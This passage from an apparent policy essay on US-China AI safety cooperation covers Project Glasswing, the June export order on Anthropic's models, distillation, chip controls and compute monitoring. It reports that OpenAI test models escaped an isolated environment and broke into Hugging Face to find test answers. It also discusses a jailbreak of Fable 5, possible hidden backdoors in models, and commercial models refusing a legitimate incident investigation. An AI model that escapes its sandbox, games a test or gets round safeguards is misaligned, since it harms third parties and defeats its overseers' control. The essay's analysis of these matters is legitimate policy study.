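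In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) weighs benefits against risks more directly, saying he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". Whether A should agree depends on how dangerous it thinks B's systems are. Suppose A believes they have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would do A 100 units of harm. A technique that cuts this chance by a quarter prevents 2.5 units of harm to A on average, so A should share it if B's extra capability would do A less harm than that. If A puts the original chance at 1 per cent, the technique prevents only 0.25 units. The benefit would also disappear if risk compensation led B to use its safer systems a third more often.

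Sheehan favours sharing approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. He accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and suggests discussing broader approaches if technical exchanges seem too risky. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) goes further and supports joint research and joint attempts to make models misbehave. RAND prefers non-technical subjects. It thinks the United States could also learn from China on these, since all three Chinese AI regulations it considered require some form of incident reporting.

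Chinese assessments put more weight on politics. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are more political than technical, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which presents the Chinese idea of a "shared future for humankind", also blames export controls and technological blockades for weakening cooperation. These writers see the controls as a cause of distrust, while American supporters see them as a response to the danger that China will turn AI into military power.

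The Singapore document, whose steering committee included Chinese and Western researchers, is more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues. It lists some evaluations among the areas where rivals have a common interest, and says that sharing much of what safety researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which matter more for loss of control than most protocols. But its contributors were attending a conference on AI safety and were likely to favour cooperation.

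People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for a dialogue between the two governments. Seven were former American officials, and the other six took part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software.

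Their second choice is surprising, because a model that finds flaws is among the defences most easily converted to offensive use. Open-source software may be an exception because anyone can read the code and both countries depend on it. A could publish a repair without lending B the model that found the flaw, although attackers could use the repair to find the same flaw on machines whose owners had not yet installed it. The views of thirteen people, whom Kimmel found largely through his own contacts, cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that sharing what a model produces may be easier than sharing the model.

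### What a rival would learn from one method

The form in which A shares a method matters as much as the method's research area. If RLHF were new, for example, A would have to decide how much of it to show B.

If A published only a paper, B would learn that the method worked, and roughly how. OpenAI's paper gave the three steps, the number of prompts and a way to reduce the alignment tax. B could avoid many failed experiments, but it would still need its own model, contractors and engineers. A capable rival might need only the paper to make its own systems safer, just as Soviet engineers could have built a simple lock from a description. The rival could also use the paper to make its models more useful.

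Code would save B more time, because it would contain the exact settings that kept the training stable. B could run the code with rankings from its own staff, who might reward effective propaganda or obedience to military orders. If A also sent its contractors' rankings, B would get thousands of human judgements without paying for them, though it would still not have A's model.

In joint tests, B's staff would question A's model. They would learn how capable it was and which tricks got round its safeguards, and those tricks might work on other models A had trained in the same way. They could also record the answers and train their own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Xiao notes that the debate in Washington over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models grew more heated after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

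B could do some of this testing through an ordinary public service, so joint tests would add the most if A gave the testers special access. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such access could compromise the model or the systems around it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a similar warning from Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety technology.

If A handed over the model itself, B would have the results of RLHF without needing to understand the method. B could then train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests while keeping its ability to follow instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and the release of such models as irreversible. The transfer would therefore give B the capability and leave B to decide whether to keep the safeguards.

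A might therefore prefer to publish the paper and keep the rest. RAND considers the objection that secrecy would only delay Chinese researchers, who would probably discover most of the same methods anyway. It replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress became much faster. But if the method also made an escape less likely, withholding it would leave B's systems more dangerous to both countries during those months.

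## Observed cases: AI models used for cyber defence

In 2026 the American company Anthropic faced a choice much like state A's, because it had built a model that could both find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and described it as better at this work than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

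Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

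Google and Microsoft sell AI models of their own, so Anthropic was helping competitors improve their products. It had good reason to accept this, because much of the world depends on their operating systems, browsers and data centres, and a flaw in them endangers Anthropic's customers too. Anthropic could also withdraw the partners' access to Mythos, since they used it as an online service.

Some of the benefit reached people who had no access. Anthropic reported the flaws in OpenBSD and in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and the maintainers repaired them. Anyone who installs the updates is safer, including Chinese banks and ministries. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check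 that the two match. Anthropic could therefore prove later what it had known in April without giving attackers a list of unrepaired flaws.

A hash can't prove that the list is complete, though. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws, reports 95 and passes the other five to its country's intelligence service. A foreign government would see 95 repairs and have no way of knowing about the rest. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its model can be used for both defence and attack. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

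By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so it was offering defenders a head start of less than a year.

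Partners could now find flaws faster than they could deal with them, and spent most of their effort checking reports, passing them on and repairing the software. This delay makes a flaw-finding model easier to convert into a weapon. If state B borrowed such a model, found 1,000 flaws in a month and could repair 100 a month, 500 would still be open after five months, and an attacker with the same model would need only one of them.

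### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, used either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

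| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic began admitting about 150 more, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anyone could use Fable 5, and a few partners could use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 trusted US organisations could use Mythos 5 again |
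| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anyone could use Fable 5 again, while Anthropic and the government discussed Mythos 5 for foreign partners |

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. One was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got round Fable 5's safeguards. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy seen by Reuters (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, according to one unnamed person who could not say which group it was or how it had gained access (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic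 said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the order.

The jailbreak seems a weak reason for such a broad order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so this jailbreak would have given China no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said instead that the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the problem.

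Anthropic's tests do not address the larger worry that a foreign intelligence service might get hold of Mythos itself. There is little public evidence on this. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its finding.

The order was also legally novel. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had for years advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

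To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also stops harmless requests more often. It also promised to let government testers examine important new models before release, to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to set aside computing power for government research. The government would therefore see new models earlier than most allies or rivals. Lutnick had kept the right to change the list of trusted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the department could still withdraw access after the controls ended.

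### What allies and China asked for

Grieco expected states to worry less about an ally's gains than about an adversary's, yet the June order treated allies and adversaries alike. The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) that British officials asked for an exception and were told there was "zero chance". The European Union had already complained of being left out. In May, Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) described European banks and governments that could not test their defences against Mythos while American companies could. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, and the order ended it days later. It is unclear whether the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun to use the model, because The Next Web describes the agency both as still negotiating and as among those cut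 off.

One explanation is that Washington feared leaks through its allies more than it feared the allies themselves. Suppose sharing a model with an ally brings the United States a benefit of 10, because the ally's networks become safer, and a leak to China would do harm of 200. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 5 per cent, however friendly the ally is. This resembles the earlier three-actor example, in which A held back because an escaped AI might capture the copy that A sent to B. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described one such worry about a Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that officials thought was too close to China.

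But fear of leaks does not easily explain why the list of 26 June contained only American organisations. By then the government was approving users one by one, so it could have approved the Bank of England or a French hospital network. It may also have wanted to bargain with access, which would give it a reason to withhold access even from states it trusted. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), AI models had become instruments of American influence, and the White House judged allies by how much they helped the United States win the AI race. The evidence is ambiguous in the same way as Grieco's from the Tokyo Round, where a state that wanted better terms behaved much like one that feared its partner's gains.

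Chatham House argues that withholding the models from allies and foreign safety institutes also weakens the trust and shared evidence that countries would need in a common emergency. If allies respond by relying less on American models, the United States loses some of the influence that access was meant to bring. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French AI company. Singapore's government told parliament in July that it would keep access to models from several providers because export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape who could use the best ones, according to its digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

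TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* cites a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

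This is the closest real case to state B asking state A for its model, and the refusal is what realists would predict. China could have wanted Mythos to protect its banks, to attack American ones, or to learn how the model worked, and nobody present could have established which. But the refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic already barred people in China from using any of its products and so did not have to weigh this request on its merits. There was also no common AI threat at the time. The dangers under discussion were mostly human attackers with better tools, and each government could expect some of them to be working for the other.

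### Copying by distillation

Albergotti also mentions a fear that China would copy Mythos by distillation, which means training its own model on Mythos's answers. A developer can do this without access to the original's parameters. Companies legitimately distill their own models because the second model can be smaller and cheaper to run.

Distillation makes it riskier for state A to offer state B a defence as an online service, even though A can stop the service whenever B misbehaves. If B had distilled the model, B would keep part of the benefit after being cut off, so A's threat to stop the service would be less of a deterrent.

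The answers a model gives determine what a rival can copy. If Fable 5 refuses to write an attack, the rival has no answer to learn from, so safeguards protect against copying as well as misuse. But this protection is incomplete. Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill with software flaws to its general strength in programming and reasoning, and a public model demonstrates both abilities whenever it helps with ordinary code.

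Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling their models. The chairmen of two US House committees later found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. It is hard to say how much, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research and American companies have a commercial interest in describing competitors as copyists. At the time of the June order, DeepSeek's newest model was roughly level with American models released in February and March. That gap of a few months could reflect either copying or competent engineering.

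Distillation could also add to the common danger from AI. According to MeriTalk, the two chairmen warned that an unauthorised copy may lack the safeguards of the original. A state that copied a model this way could gain its abilities without the work that made it safer. An American official would want to prevent this whether they cared only about relative gains or only about keeping AI under control.

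### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, two weeks after the controls ended, Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into several internal systems over a weekend, taking tens of thousands of actions. The agent reached some internal datasets and login credentials but did not tamper with the public models. Hugging Face did not know whose AI it was.

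Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws, and for the test it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI found no sign of any wider aim.

This was a small example of a common AI threat. The models acted outside their developer's control and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. But they had a narrow goal, and Hugging Face stopped them within days. By the end of July, OpenAI had found only a few other intrusions, all into accounts on other services. Nobody had to consider whether civilisation was at stake, so the case cannot show how rivals would behave if it were.

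To understand what the agent had done, Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, whose makers it did not name. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials at risk and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days.

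Hugging Face says it used GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack after an AI-assisted monitoring system detected it. Some later accounts also credit GLM 5.2 with the detection, which Hugging Face does not.

### Why the American models refused

Requests from defenders and attackers can look the same, which makes them hard to separate with a filter that reads only the text. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 such requests containing attack commands, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. Blocking them all would stop the 10 from attackers but also deny help to the defenders who sent the other 990, while answering them all would help the attackers too. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

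Providers can serve defenders better if they know who is asking. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders. In October, Anthropic expanded its own programme, which gives vetted security teams one of three levels of access to its best models, with fewer requests blocked.

Checking identities helps with companies, because a hospital's security team is unlikely to attack anyone. It would help much less with a rival state. Even if A could be certain that a request came from B's government, A couldn't tell from that whether B meant to use the answer for defence or attack, because the same government would be responsible for defending B's power grid and planning attacks on A's.

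Hugging Face met with refusals because of usage safeguards, not export policy, since it is an American company and the June order was no longer in force. Export policy may have contributed indirectly, because Anthropic built its new filter to satisfy the government, and that filter blocks more harmless requests than the old one did. But Hugging Face did not name the providers, so outsiders cannot tell whether that filter was involved.

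No one in China chose to help. Z.ai had published GLM 5.2 in mid-June, so Hugging Face could use it without asking permission. Grieco's theory is about a state deciding whether to accept a bargain when it knows its partner may gain more. There was no bargain in this case, and Z.ai could not have known that its model would be used against an escaped American AI. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence that a common threat overcomes fear of relative gains.

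The Hugging Face case is better evidence about what a defender will accept. Hugging Face used a rival country's tool because it worked, and the company seems to have gained far more than the supplier, Z.ai. Z.ai got publicity and perhaps some future customers, but it did not get the log or the stolen credentials because they never left Hugging Face's machines. Under Grieco's formula, even a user that cares a lot about relative gains (a high k) has no reason to refuse a tool that benefits it more than the supplier.

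### The dispute over Chinese models

The incident quickly led to a policy argument. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Sacks, by then a former adviser, said American safeguards had impaired the defence and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handled without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders needed open models that they could use without anyone's permission. His business depends on such models. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The intruders were also models with their refusals turned down, which complicates the case for fewer safeguards.

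Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, used the case to argue against treating AI as a zero-sum contest. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and that they compete with American ones, the usual reasons for banning them. But he argues that a US ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help, and would have shown attackers everywhere, including in China, that American companies were defending themselves without the best tools available. He wants officials to judge models by their performance on particular tasks, using tests designed by people who work in cyber defence, rather than by country.

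Sherman's example depends on Hugging Face having no other good option. It might have found an adequate American open-weight model or obtained trusted access in advance. Hugging Face does not say whether it tried other open models. The two House chairmen, who disagree with Sherman, give him some support because they also concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

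The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. They compare Chinese models to the telephone equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairmen think Chinese AI models are following the same path. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their examples of companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen also think that China distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, and that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests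 do not reveal.

An annex to the chairmen's report covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Zhipu is another name for Z.ai, so the chairmen were concerned about the same company whose model had helped Hugging Face four months earlier.

Companies and governments can reasonably disagree about such a model. Suppose an American company gains 10 from using it and the Chinese supplier gains 2, so the company considers it a good deal. Suppose also that each new user adds 15 to China's future power over the United States by making the American economy a little more dependent on China. The company has no reason to count that, since the harm falls on the whole country. An American official who does count it sees a gain of 10 for the United States and 17 for China, and by Grieco's formula would refuse if k were above about 1.4.

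The figure of 15 is invented, and the dispute is largely about the real figure, which probably varies with the use. A model that reads logs on an isolated machine can't easily send anything to Beijing, and an investigator can check its conclusions against the log. It could still have been trained to overlook certain attackers, much as Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch in American locks. A model that writes code for thousands of products is more dangerous, because a flaw it introduced might go unnoticed for years. The chairmen's proposals partly reflect this difference. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models. It isn't clear that these measures would have stopped a private company such as Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2.

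Open-weight models are also harder for governments to withdraw than Mythos. European organisations lost access to Mythos 5 because of one letter from the US government, but neither the US nor China can recall a copy of GLM 5.2 that is already on a company's own machines. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test an open-weight model before they need it. The Chinese government could still stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, and a defender relying on an old copy might then fall behind attackers within months.

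## Observed cases: control of computing power

Hugging Face could investigate its intruder with a downloaded model because it had the chips to run one. States A and B would need far more chips to search a whole country's software for flaws or run defensive agents around the clock. They could use the same chips to train a stronger model or plan a military operation, and switching between these uses takes little more than loading a different program.

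Compute can be converted to more uses than any other defence, because its owner can apply it to nearly anything AI can do. A list of unrepaired flaws can be turned into a weapon more quickly, but only for breaking into computers. An American export rule reproduced by FR Tracker mentions electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hostile countries were already using AI, some of it American, for cyberattacks and surveillance.

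It is also hard to deny chips to an army without denying them to the rest of the country. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to give its armed forces the best commercial AI. American controls aimed only at the Chinese military therefore worked poorly, and the United States began to restrict the whole country.

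### American controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, first restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two weaknesses in the early approach. Chinese developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and manufacturers could comply with a limit on how fast chips exchange data by selling chips with adjustable speeds.

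In December 2024 the Bureau added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration never enforced it.

American policy then loosened in one respect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell China certain chips that are good but not the best available, such as Nvidia's H200. The conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to users in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The Institute for Security and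 Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

### The November 2026 rule

For years the controls mainly covered chips that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could often rent the same computing power instead. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company that used restricted Nvidia chips through third parties. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the bill has not become law.

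The Bureau acted first, with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the two main licence requirements.

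One control covers advanced chips for data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips of similar speed. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for a good deal of testing, but not enough to train a leading 2026 model in a reasonable time.

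A provider cannot get under the threshold by splitting its chips among several sites that it runs as one. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The other requirement covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The background to this requirement is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

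### Whether a lead buys safety

Many supporters of the controls believe that the first country to build AI with human-level abilities in all areas will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some also argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead. Suppose A needs six months to test a new system properly and is four months ahead of B. B will overtake A if A runs the tests, but if chip controls extend the lead to eight months, A can finish them and still be first.

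The early race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. When both sides know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. The later model by Stafford and colleagues is less encouraging, because a bitter rival that falls behind may gamble by deploying an inferior system before the leader wins.

A lead allows extra testing only if those who hold it are willing to give some of it up, and America's lead belongs to several companies that are also racing each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. That is some evidence that companies will give up time for safety. President Trump, however, has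 resisted slowing down for fear of China.

Even if A uses its lead well, that doesn't make B's systems safer. B reaches the same capability eight months later and may release its model untested, and if that model escapes, it can attack A as easily as B. A would have to use its lead to build defences against B's mistakes or else give B the safety methods it had developed. A therefore still has to decide whether to share, though the lead may let it delay that decision until it knows more about what is worth sharing.

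### How much the controls slow China

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt China comes from its own government. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September, and a government is unlikely to use a summit to ask for something it doesn't need. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that stopping the "spiral" of new controls matters a great deal to Beijing, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

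Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of controls. The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek's models and Huawei's work on chips as signs that the policy is failing. No one can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips, so a gap of a few months is compatible with the controls mattering a lot or hardly at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but his claim is plausible because developers generally do better with more chips.

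The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a Chinese factory, finer than the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the American limits began. China had been trying to build an independent chip industry long before 2022, but the controls probably made the effort more urgent. Rhodium Group's *All In*, on the October 2023 rules, described the policy as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States even as China hurried to replace American technology.

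If that bet fails, the United States would lose bargaining power as well as a way to slow Chinese AI. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can persuade a laggard to show restraint by offering something it wants. Xi's request suggests that China wants access to chips, which the United States might offer in return for inspections or a halt to dangerous research. The offer would be worth much less once China could make equally good chips at home.

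### The effect on trust

*A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy has blocked progress towards international AI safety rules, which would be of little use without China. It also warns that a side that fears losing the race may attack data centres or, in China's case, move against Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips.

China's commerce ministry objected to the November rule within a day. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures. China has its own controls to use, including a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to end later that month.

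Yet the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that their earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. These talks are evidence against the strongest version of the argument about trust. They are weaker evidence about whether China would let American inspectors into a data centre, which would take far more trust than a summit does.

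Countries outside the contest also suspect that safety can be an excuse. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that safety must not serve as a pretext for the "denial of technology", according to Roytburg. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also called for human control over AI, so he was not dismissing the danger. Pakistan has been refused safety technology before, when the United States declined to give it locks for its nuclear weapons. Dar's concern is about relative gains. If safety rules keep advanced chips out of poorer countries, everyone may be safer, but the countries that already have the chips stay ahead.

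Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. They included Russia, Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counted eight more soon afterwards. Xi presented WAICO as a way to meet the needs of developing countries and promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI safe, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

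WAICO gives China ready access to the alternative partners that matter in Snidal's model. Two of its founders, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries that now need licences for American chips, which may make Chinese chips more attractive to them. But the other members have little advanced AI to offer China, and WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. WAICO can't bring the two main rivals into a joint defence unless the United States joins or works with it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* presents the year's many summits as a sign that the two countries are moving apart.

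### Lending compute for defence only

A might try to find a middle option between giving B chips outright and giving it nothing. It could let B use a monitored data centre for safety tests and defensive agents, or sell B chips that report where they are and what they are doing. Both ideas have some political support. One US Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. Both proposals would need much of the same monitoring and verification as sharing compute with a rival, though neither is a plan to do that.

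| What A would need to know | How it could find out | Whether it can do so now |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Time how long each takes to answer a coded request | Yes, roughly |
| Who is using them | Check customers' identity and ownership | In part, because a front company can hide the real user |
| How much work they do | Read usage and electricity records | Yes in A's own data centre, less reliably in B's |
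| Which program they are running | Have each chip sign a record of it | In part, though someone with physical access may forge the record |
| Whether the work is defensive | Inspect the code, data and results | Only for simple tests that both sides have agreed |
| What B does with its other chips | Inspect B's own data centres | No |

A chip's location is the easiest property to check because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. This check would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whoever is using it.

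The purpose of a computation is much harder to determine. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to obey military orders can involve the same calculations on different data. A would have to read B's data to tell them apart, and B might not want to share it.

The November rule already distinguishes by purpose in one case, since Stan notes that it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. American officials were therefore willing to treat some uses of the same chips as harmless. An exemption for "safety research" would be easier to abuse because the term covers so much, whereas a recommendation system is a familiar commercial product.

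Even perfect monitoring would not prevent the problem in the last row of the table. Suppose B has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for safety work. A lends it another 5,000 and confirms that B uses them only for safety. B can then move its existing safety work onto the borrowed chips and train a stronger model on the 5,000 this frees. The effect on B's power is the same as if A had given it 5,000 chips with no conditions. A avoids this only if B uses the loan for safety work it would not otherwise have done, and A can't confirm that without knowing how B uses all its chips.

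The owner of a chip may tamper with it, so it would be safer to begin in A's own data centre, where B's engineers can't touch the hardware. B would then worry that A was spying on its models. The two could avoid that at first by using programs they had written together to test only open-weight models such as GLM 5.2, which both can already download. A trial on a few hundred chips would apparently fall below the threshold in the November rule, and would free so few of B's own chips for other work that A might not mind.

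A can also switch off compute in its own data centre, which it can't do with a copied model. B would keep the results, including anything it had trained, but not the means to produce more. Chips sold to China under the January policy are harder to take back. The November rule restricts rented compute because Chinese companies were using it in third countries with little supervision. A licence for closely monitored safety work would be compatible with that purpose if American officials trusted the monitoring.

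## Observed cases: sharing warnings and intelligence

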